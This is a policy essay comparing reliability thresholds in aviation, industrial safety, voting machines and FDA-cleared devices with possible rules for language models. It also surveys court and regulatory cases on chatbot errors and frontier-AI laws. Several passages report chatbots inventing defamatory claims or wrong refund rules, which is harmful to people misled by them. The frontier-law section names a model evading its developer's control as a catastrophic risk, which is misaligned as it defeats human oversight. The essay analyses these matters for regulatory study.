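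Software doesn't fit this method because it does not wear out, and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, so it relies on "development assurance", which means checking how engineers specified, built and verified the system. DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, has five levels, the strictest being for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The level determines how much checking the developer must do and does not represent a measured failure rate.

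Such a standard would be hard for a language model to meet. Engineers can trace a line of conventional aircraft code to the requirement it implements and check that tests cover it. Training adjusts billions of a model's parameters together, so nobody can point to the ones that implement a requirement such as "do not invent rights for tenants".

The FAA also exempts emergency lighting and some escape equipment from the probability limits because evacuations happen in too many ways for the agency to specify test scenarios. It requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. The uses of a general-purpose chatbot are at least as hard to list as the ways an evacuation can happen.

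### Safety functions in factories

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers functions such as closing a gas valve when the pressure gets too high. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* distinguishes what a safety function must do from how likely it must be to do it satisfactorily. IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs uses one scale for functions needed at most once a year and another for functions needed more often.

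| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A risk assessment determines which level a function needs, and engineers then calculate whether the design reaches it. Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault once in a million hours on average, and staff test it once a year. A fault will go unnoticed for about half a year on average, so the chance that the valve is broken when needed is roughly 8,760 ÷ 2 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 228, which is within the range for SIL 2.

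Adding a second valve, so that either can shut off the gas, reduces the chance of failure to about 1 in 39,000 if the two fail independently. But if 10% of faults affect both valves, the formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) give about 1 in 2,200, which is SIL 3 rather than SIL 4. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared faults.

The *SIL Methodology Brochure* from ABB, a maker of industrial equipment, explains that verifying a safety function means checking the system's architecture and the method used to design the function, as well as the calculated failure rate. If a design misses its target, the engineers can add equipment, test it more often or reduce the danger in another way. They cannot do a comparable calculation for a chatbot, because it has no parts with known failure rates from which to work out how often it will give bad legal advice.

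### Counting marks on ballots

Voting machines come closer to having a threshold that inspectors can test directly. The Federal Election Commission's 2002 standards set a target of no more than one error in 10 million ballot positions (places where a voter can make a mark), and a maximum of one in 500,000 during testing. On ballots with 100 positions each, that maximum is one error per 5,000 ballots.

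Under the test procedure, a voting machine passed if it read about 1.55 million ballot positions without an error. If it made one error, it had to reach a preset total of about 3.13 million without another. Testers knew the correct reading for every position because they had prepared the ballots.

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires voting systems in federal elections to meet an error-rate standard. The standard covers only errors attributable to the machine, so it excludes a voter's mistake in ticking the wrong box. Faint or stray marks are harder to classify, because officials must first agree on what the voter meant.

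The act refers to the standards in force when Congress passed it. The Election Assistance Commission adopted version 2.0 of its voluntary guidelines in 2021, but a new edition cannot by itself change the act's limit. This makes the law predictable but ties it to a test from 2002. That is tolerable for ballot counting, which has changed little, but a 2002 test of language software would be useless today.

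### An eye test with two pass marks

Medical regulators have already applied numerical thresholds to AI. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the agency's decision summary, specifies that the device detects more than mild retinopathy in adults who have diabetes but no previous diagnosis of the eye disease, and that it works with one model of camera.

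The software failed when it disagreed with specialists at a reading centre, who graded more detailed images of the same patients. Before the trial, the company set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of patients without it whom the software clears. These thresholds reflected regulatory requirements and the number of participants the company expected to enrol. The software identified 173 of 198 patients with the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (89.5%).

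Both scores beat their thresholds, but the evidence for sensitivity was less conclusive. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports an adjusted sensitivity of 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been below the 85% threshold. Another 33 patients got no result because their photographs were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. If those 10 counted as misses, sensitivity would fall to 83.2%, below the threshold. Leaving them out is defensible because the instructions require staff to retest or refer anyone without a result, but a patient with the disease whom nobody follows up is no better off than one the software missed.

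An almost identical version had achieved 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the clinical trial partly to the use of clinic staff with only four hours' training to take the photographs, and partly to a more demanding reference standard. The trial was a better guide to ordinary use. It also gave the FDA a figure to compare with the performance of ophthalmologists, whose average sensitivity using a standard examination was 33%, 34% and 73% in earlier studies.

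Because the software's function is defined narrowly, some errors that matter to patients are not counted as failures. The software did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. These misses were excluded because the software does not test for glaucoma, and its label tells doctors so.

The company locked the software before the trial and gave the FDA a protocol specifying which later changes would need a new submission. The FDA separately cleared a later version in June 2022. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company tested that version on data from the original trial. Reusing stored images makes it much cheaper to check an update, although a developer could gradually tune its software to those images.

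### The FDA and generative AI

The FDA is less sure how to evaluate devices that generate text. In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, it warned that their range of inputs and outputs "may be too large" for its usual sample-based testing to be practical (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency suggests assessing them somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, first with exam-like tests and then by checking their performance in clinical work. It would evaluate the final product rather than the underlying model alone.

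Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists five ways to do the clinical check, ranging from analysing existing data to running a new study. One is "shadow deployment", in which a product typically runs alongside normal care without affecting it. The evidence required would depend on how much the product does by itself and how serious the consequences could be. According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

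The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not draft guidance and does not propose a policy change. The agency has since received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). DHInsights, a digital health publication, notes that the FDA paper raises the difficult question of what level of accuracy is "good enough", given that human clinicians also make mistakes.

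Accounts differ on whether the FDA has authorised a language-model device. McGuireWoods' *A pathway for clinical AI developers opens* (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 UpDoc announced clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. An FDA clearance letter (2025) shows that the agency had cleared an UpDoc insulin product on 23 December 2025. But after the discussion paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none with generative AI.

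Both statements could be true if the FDA regards UpDoc as a dose calculator and does not count the conversational part as generative AI. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cautioned that the June announcement might refer to a different, newer clearance. The FDA's public record for the December product does not identify an underlying model.

In that product, a doctor sets the treatment plan, and the patient reports blood glucose readings and symptoms by voice or text. A fixed algorithm then calculates the insulin dose. *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, says the language model handles the conversation.

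The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to an earlier insulin product. The clinical studies entry in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* reads only "Not applicable". The evidence was software documentation and studies of whether patients and doctors could use the product safely. UpDoc may make certain changes without a new clearance if the updated software passes all its automated tests and keeps its "deterministic insulin dosing logic".

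The summary includes no error rate for the conversation, where a mistake could still be dangerous. If a patient reports a reading of 110 and the software records 210, the algorithm will calculate a dose for 210, even if it works correctly. UpDoc's clearance is a precedent for pairing a language model with a tightly controlled medical function, but not for measuring the model's reliability.

### The same conditions applied to language models

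The limits for aircraft systems, safety valves, voting machines and IDx-DR all depend on the same five conditions. The table applies them to a general-purpose chatbot and to an imaginary model that only records spoken glucose readings.

| Condition | General-purpose chatbot | Model that records glucose readings |
|---|---|---|
| One function | Thousands of different tasks | Turn a spoken reading into a number |
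| Agreed failure | Varies by task, and often disputed | The recorded number differs from the spoken one |
| Bounded conditions | Almost any user or subject | Diabetes patients using one app in listed languages |
| Fixed version | Frequent changes to the model, instructions and tools | Possible if the supplier keeps the same version available |
| Way to gather evidence | Separate tests for each task | Recordings with known readings |

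A law could deal with the fourth condition by requiring the chatbot's developer to freeze each approved version, though this would delay improvements as well as new faults. Separate pass marks for, say, 50 common tasks would help with the first condition. But if the chatbot failed only on tenancy law, banning it would deprive people of its help with the other 49 tasks. The regulator could instead require it to decline questions about tenancy law, which would make the threshold a rule about one use of the chatbot.

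The glucose model is much easier to regulate. By the rule of three, about 3,000 independent recordings without an error would support a limit of one wrong reading in 1,000. The recordings would have to include different accents, background noise and patients who correct themselves halfway through a number. The app would also need to stop the model from answering when a patient asks whether to skip dinner, because giving advice is a different function with different failures.

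Keeping the model version fixed may be the hardest part for a small company. Innolitics cites reports from 2024 that UpDoc used models from several suppliers, including GPT-4. If a supplier withdraws a model, the company has to repeat its tests on the replacement, even if its own code has not changed.

These numerical limits help officials decide whether to approve an airliner or a diagnostic device that already needs approval. None of them determines who needs approval, as unreliability did in India's clause.

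### Unforeseen uses of cars and drugs

People also use cars and medicines in ways their makers did not foresee, yet many governments approve both before sale. It would be a mistake to exempt chatbots from approval just because nobody can list all their uses.

But a car's main safety functions stay the same across most of those uses. Brakes that work on the school run also work on pizza deliveries, so a braking test covers both. A chatbot's accuracy on recipes is much weaker evidence of its accuracy on tenancy law.

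Medicines are a closer comparison, because a drug that works for one disease may be useless or harmful for another. The FDA approves a drug for stated conditions after weighing its benefits and risks, without applying one failure rate to all drugs. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, but they can examine the patient and are responsible for the decision. A person who asks a chatbot about an unapproved use may have no such help. Medicines are therefore a better precedent for approving a chatbot for a named use, such as checking drug interactions, than for setting one reliability threshold for everything it does.

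Approval by use has a serious gap, because a company can avoid it by not claiming a regulated use. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are outside the FDA's remit, although nearly a quarter of language-model users in one study had used the models for mental health. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted in the article, said that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". A general chatbot that people ask about their insulin may not need clearance, even though an app that records glucose readings for an insulin calculator can.

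## Accuracy claims and disclaimers before courts and regulators

A company that sells a chatbot can stay outside medical regulation by not claiming a medical use. But if it advertises an error rate, or its chatbot gives a customer false information, regulators and courts can examine that specific statement. Several areas of law already attach consequences to unreliability in this way, after release and without requiring anyone to decide whether a model is unreliable in general.

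### Advertised error rates

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patient records for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised error rates below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two limits are equal, so hospitals could not tell from the figures alone how the two kinds of error differed.

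A hospital would also need to know what unit the company was counting, such as summaries or sentences. Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 severe errors. If the rate were per 100,000 sentences, and each summary had 20 sentences, there could be about 1,080.

In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton settled an investigation into these claims. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the state considered the severe rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the advertising "may have violated" its consumer protection law. Pieces must now explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, though the Attorney General can end it after one. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it stood by its rate, and Healthcare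 Dive reports that the company said the settlement was not financial.

The true rate of severe errors is unknown and would be expensive to measure. By the rule of three, clinicians would have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 100,000.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a clearer case against Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that Workado claimed over 98% accuracy on all types of text, although the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing. On other AI-generated text, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

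The FTC approved its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The company may not make claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". It must keep that evidence, describe it on its website within a day of making a claim, and email eligible customers about the settlement. The order runs for 20 years, with some exceptions.

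Neither case set a minimum level of accuracy. Workado could keep selling a detector that is right 53% of the time if it advertised that figure. The FTC also didn't have to define reliability for all software, because Workado had claimed a specific score on a specific task, and its customers were submitting marketing copy. Regulators have much less to check when a company calls its chatbot "our smartest model yet."

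### ChatGPT's warnings and Air Canada's chatbot

Companies more often publish a warning than an error rate. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, such warnings helped OpenAI defeat a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Walters had been accused of embezzlement.

*Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (Loeb & Loeb, 2025) reports that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, had seen repeated warnings, and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Walters also conceded he had suffered no actual damages.

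Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. Cason replied that under such a rule a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all", however careful it was. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he offered none. The court therefore refused to find negligence merely because the model could make errors, as every language model can.

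The case's weakness limits its value as a precedent. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that accepting general disclaimers as a sufficient defense would end suits of this kind. It also questions the court's reliance on industry practice, since a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the practice a court would judge it by.

Air Canada lost a much smaller case in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced fare after travelling. It also linked to a page that contradicted this, according to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

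Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2024). It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of a company's website against another. Lerners reports that Moffatt received $812.02, including $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

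Riehl and Moffatt could both have checked the answers they received. Riehl was an experienced user who doubted what he read, whereas Moffatt was a customer who asked an airline about its own fares and bought a ticket because he believed the reply. The tribunal's reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot worked or how often it was wrong about other fares.

### Defamation rulings in 2026

German judges were less receptive to the argument that users know AI makes mistakes. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, described a publishing house as known for dubious business practices and subscription traps. The software had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

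German law gives search engines some protection when they only list other people's pages. The court decided that an overview was Google's own statement because it contained connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Without that theory, the publisher would have had nobody to sue for the false connection, because it did not appear on the linked pages.

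Google argued that users know they must not trust AI-generated information blindly. The court answered that people are normally liable for false statements even if a reader could disprove them. It added that the overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would be far less useful if everyone had to check all its links. The ruling therefore leaves some doubt about whether a prominent warning inside the overview would have helped Google.

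Google plans to appeal, according to ASIS International, and has said that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews provide accurate information. That may well be true, but it did not rebut the publisher's claim, which depended on saved copies of two false overviews and not on Google's error rate.

In Delaware, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. On 24 July, the judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Google relied on its disclaimers, but the judge had no evidence of what they said, how prominent they were or which users had seen them, and did not yet decide what effect they had. The Georgia court had ruled on *Walters* only after both sides had gathered evidence.

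Starbuck also alleges that he warned Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 statements appeared. These warnings could matter more than the disclaimers because, as a public figure, he must prove that the people responsible knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Knowing that a chatbot sometimes makes mistakes is different from knowing that it keeps repeating a particular false claim. The Munich court also noted that the publisher had told Google about the false overviews before going to court.

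The chatbot's reliability is an awkward issue for both sides in the Delaware case. Starbuck claims that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replies that he cannot call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its admission. The judge accepted the number as possible at this early stage, but Starbuck will eventually have to prove that other people received the statements.

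Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have stronger evidence of loss. A Google AI tool produced a false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and customers cancelled contracts. The company is seeking more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to state court.

### A warning as shield or admission

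In *Walters*, OpenAI defended itself by pointing to its warnings, while Walters tried to use OpenAI's knowledge of the same problem as an admission of fault. India's IT minister had taken an approach closer to Walters's in 2024, when he treated Google's remark that Gemini "may not always be reliable" as an unacceptable excuse. Under the permission rule that followed, a company's own disclaimer would have been evidence that its model was "unreliable", so the safest course would have been to delete it.

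If courts treated every disclaimer as a complete defence, a company could escape liability by writing "this chatbot may make mistakes", which takes an afternoon, instead of reducing the mistakes, which may take months. Courts could avoid this without ignoring disclaimers altogether by giving more weight to specific warnings. If Air Canada's chatbot had displayed "I often get refund rules wrong, so check the fares page before you book", Jake Moffatt, the passenger in that case, would have found it harder to argue that relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

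In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) regards it as an open question whether disclaimers will keep their weight as people trust AI more. People who find a mistake in one of every ten answers learn to check, but they may stop checking if they find one in every thousand, and the same disclaimer then describes a risk they no longer expect. A disclaimer could therefore give more protection to the developer of a less accurate chatbot than to the developer of a more accurate one.

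### False personal data

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, regardless of advertising or financial loss. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what they use the data for. The rule covers only information about an identifiable person, so it can apply to a single wrong birthday but not to wrong answers about tenancy law, however many there are.

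The privacy group noyb tested the rule in April 2024 with a complaint to Austria's data protection authority. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block answers that mentioned the person's name, but this would also have blocked accurate information about them.

In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, this time in Norway, after ChatGPT told a man with no criminal record that he had murdered two of his children. The false story included correct details about his family and home town. By then OpenAI had added web search and the chatbot no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might remain inside the model.

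Disclaimers seem to offer less protection under European data protection law than in *Walters*. A task force of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that telling users about ChatGPT's limits was helpful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. The authorities have been slow to apply that view to noyb's complaints. Austria's authority passed the first complaint to Ireland's, which was still handling it in March 2025, almost 11 months after noyb filed it.

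### The EU's new product liability rules

EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and covers products marketed after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. This test is a standard, much like "unreliable", but a court applies it to one product after one injury. A warning is part of the presentation, but under the directive's recitals it cannot make an otherwise defective product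 safe.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. If a health app misreads a patient's blood sugar and recommends a dangerous dose of insulin that injures the patient, the court can ask whether people were entitled to expect better from an app sold for that purpose. A tenant who loses a month's rent because of a chatbot's false answer cannot claim compensation under the directive.

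It is unclear how courts will treat an ordinary chatbot that gives harmful advice. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, rather than minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's recitals likewise exclude information as such. A developer could argue that this also covers a chatbot's advice. An injured user could reply that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas the chatbot's software composed it, so the fault lies in the product.

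The directive also makes some cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

### AI output as evidence at trial

US courts already ask whether some AI output is reliable when they decide what a jury may hear. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rule covers an expert who uses an AI tool, but it does not clearly cover a witness who ran the tool and knows nothing about how it works.

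A proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying the same requirements to AI output presented without an expert. The latest draft, in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, would still ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate.

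Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand" and whether its training data represented the people involved. A face-matching program might work very well on passport photographs and badly on blurred footage from a car park, so a judge could admit its output in one trial and exclude it in another. Neither ruling would take the program off the market or require an overall reliability score.

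The rule may never take effect. Some public commenters thought there was no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI output without experts. Most commenters found the original term, "machine-generated", too broad, so the committee replaced it with "artificial intelligence". The judiciary's Standing Committee took no action on the draft in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

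Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. No evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to an article by Jeffrey Bellin summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

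### Harms that these laws miss

Each of these laws gives unreliability a definite meaning by covering only some cases. For each law, the table gives a simplified account of what someone must prove to win and an example of a harmful answer that the law would not cover.

| Law | What somebody must prove | Example of a harmful answer it misses |
|---|---|---|
| False advertising | The company claimed more than its evidence supported | Illegal business advice from a chatbot advertised without accuracy claims |
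| Negligent misrepresentation | Carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss | A wrong refund rule that the customer did not rely on |
| Defamation | Somebody else received a false, damaging statement about the claimant | An invented tenancy law |
| GDPR accuracy | The organisation failed to keep personal data accurate | A wrong drug dose |
| EU product liability | A defect caused injury or damage to property or data | Advice that costs a tenant a month's rent |

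Small losses spread across many people seldom lead to lawsuits, especially when the victims never used the chatbot. If employers who followed the MyCity chatbot's advice on tips took $40 from each of 5,000 workers, the total loss would be $200,000. But many of the workers would never learn that a chatbot was involved, because their employers were the ones who used it. Regulators can act for large groups, but they first have to find out what happened.

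Even claimants with large losses must link them to a particular answer. A chatbot may reply differently when asked again, so a user who didn't save the original answer has little evidence to show a court. In the Munich case, Google's overviews changed after the publisher complained, and later ones warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The publisher could prove its claim because it had kept copies. Claimants who relied on bad advice must also show that they would have acted differently without it, which is hard if they had also consulted friends and other websites.

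Companies release new models faster than courts decide cases. Moffatt waited about 15 months from his conversation with the chatbot to an award of $812.02. Walters sued in June 2023 and lost in May 2025. Starbuck first complained publicly about Google's Bard chatbot in December 2023, and the July 2026 ruling only allowed his case to continue. By then, Google had long since merged Bard into Gemini.

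Some disputes end without a ruling. Starbuck had previously sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol (Claims Journal, 2026). The two sides settled after four months, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, so no court decided how careful Meta should have been.

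## Triggers based on compute, capability and catastrophic harm

Courts can award people compensation after an AI product harms them, but this does little good after a disaster that kills hundreds. Recent laws on "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, therefore impose duties before any harm occurs. The EU, California and New York all start from the amount of computation used to train a model and do not consider how often it makes mistakes. These laws and several newer proposals also refer to what a model can do, or to the risk that it will cause a catastrophe.

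### Counting operations

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it is about as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations (additions and multiplications). The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

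Drafters like training compute as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins. For a standard language model, the total is roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold, and another 2 trillion tokens would push it over. Labelling the model "beta" does not change the total. Two auditors with the same records should reach similar totals, although they might disagree about whether to count an abandoned training run.

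The number is a much weaker guide to harm. Those 2 trillion extra tokens would not suddenly make the model dangerous. A developer can also make a model more capable without much more training, by giving it better tools or letting it work longer on each problem. As training methods improve, the same ability takes less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

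The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 with four colleagues, handles this problem badly. It tells a Commerce Department official to review the thresholds every two years so that they cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, but the July text lets the official only raise them. If more efficient training made smaller models dangerous, the official could not lower the compute threshold to cover them.

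The bill also sorts developers by size, and only a "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, has to publish a safety framework. A company that had spent $900 million would not have to publish one, whatever its model could do. Anthropic's policy proposal, published in June, combined a threshold of 10^25 operations with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Thresholds like these spare small companies the paperwork, but a company's finances are a less direct measure of a model's danger than computation is.

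A crude trigger does less damage when the duties are light, as Heim and Koessler argued. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents, and does not let California block a model. If the law covers a harmless model, the developer has only wasted some effort on reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed.

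### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act also define the disaster they are meant to prevent. In the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

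- helps someone to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, beyond what is publicly available
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

California's definition is very similar. An earlier federal draft, from June, left out the words "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

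The "single incident" requirement excludes most of the harm that an unreliable chatbot could do. If a chatbot recommended fatal doses of medicine to 60 people in different cities over a year, the death toll would be above 50, but each death would be a separate incident. Even if all 60 had been patients in one hospital on one night, the case would be hard to fit into the definition's list of conduct. The chatbot did not help to make a weapon or escape anyone's control, and an unintentional dosing error is not murder. The definition is aimed at what a model might do if it worked too well or stopped following instructions, and it leaves ordinary errors to other laws.

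A trigger defined by catastrophic harm fits its target almost perfectly, because it describes that harm. It is difficult to apply before release, because somebody has to estimate the probability of an event that may never have happened. The test in the FRONTIER Act is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Two assessors might value a model's benefits at $20 billion and agree that the worst case would cost $1 trillion. If one puts the chance of disaster at 1% and the other at 3%, their expected losses are $10 billion and $30 billion, so only the first would find the model acceptable, and neither would have much data to persuade the other.

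Under the bill, licensed private organisations would assess the largest developers. Each would propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the Commerce Department would have to find adequate. The bill sets out more procedure than India's clause did, but two licensed assessors could still examine the same company in different ways and disagree. The bill's definitions do not mention a model's reliability or accuracy.

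### Permission to release a model

The US government first tried a voluntary approach. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up federal reviews of new frontier models before release and stated that it did not require licensing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary. A voluntary scheme can work even if it is vague about which models it covers, because a company that misjudges whether its model is covered has not broken the law.

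Ten days later, the administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Claude Fable 5 model. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether, which made the result a de facto licensing regime. The administration was worried that Mythos, the class of models to which Fable 5 belongs, was too capable in cyber operations. But a developer could not have worked out from the June order what level of capability was too high, and so faced a similar uncertainty to an Indian company wondering whether its chatbot was "unreliable".

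Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would make blocking a model much harder. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

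There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a judge has to give reasons and a company can answer the evidence against it. India's permission clause offered neither protection, and it seems the sudden use of export controls in June did not either. But the word "imminent" could defeat the purpose of acting before release. A terrorist using a model to make a pathogen might still need a year of laboratory work, so the developer could argue that the danger was not imminent. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, expects the bill's success to depend on such definitions and on the burden of proof.

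Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that under the draft, the court would weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. Hashim argues that the draft, which would also override some state laws, might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and that the company plans to revise the bill.

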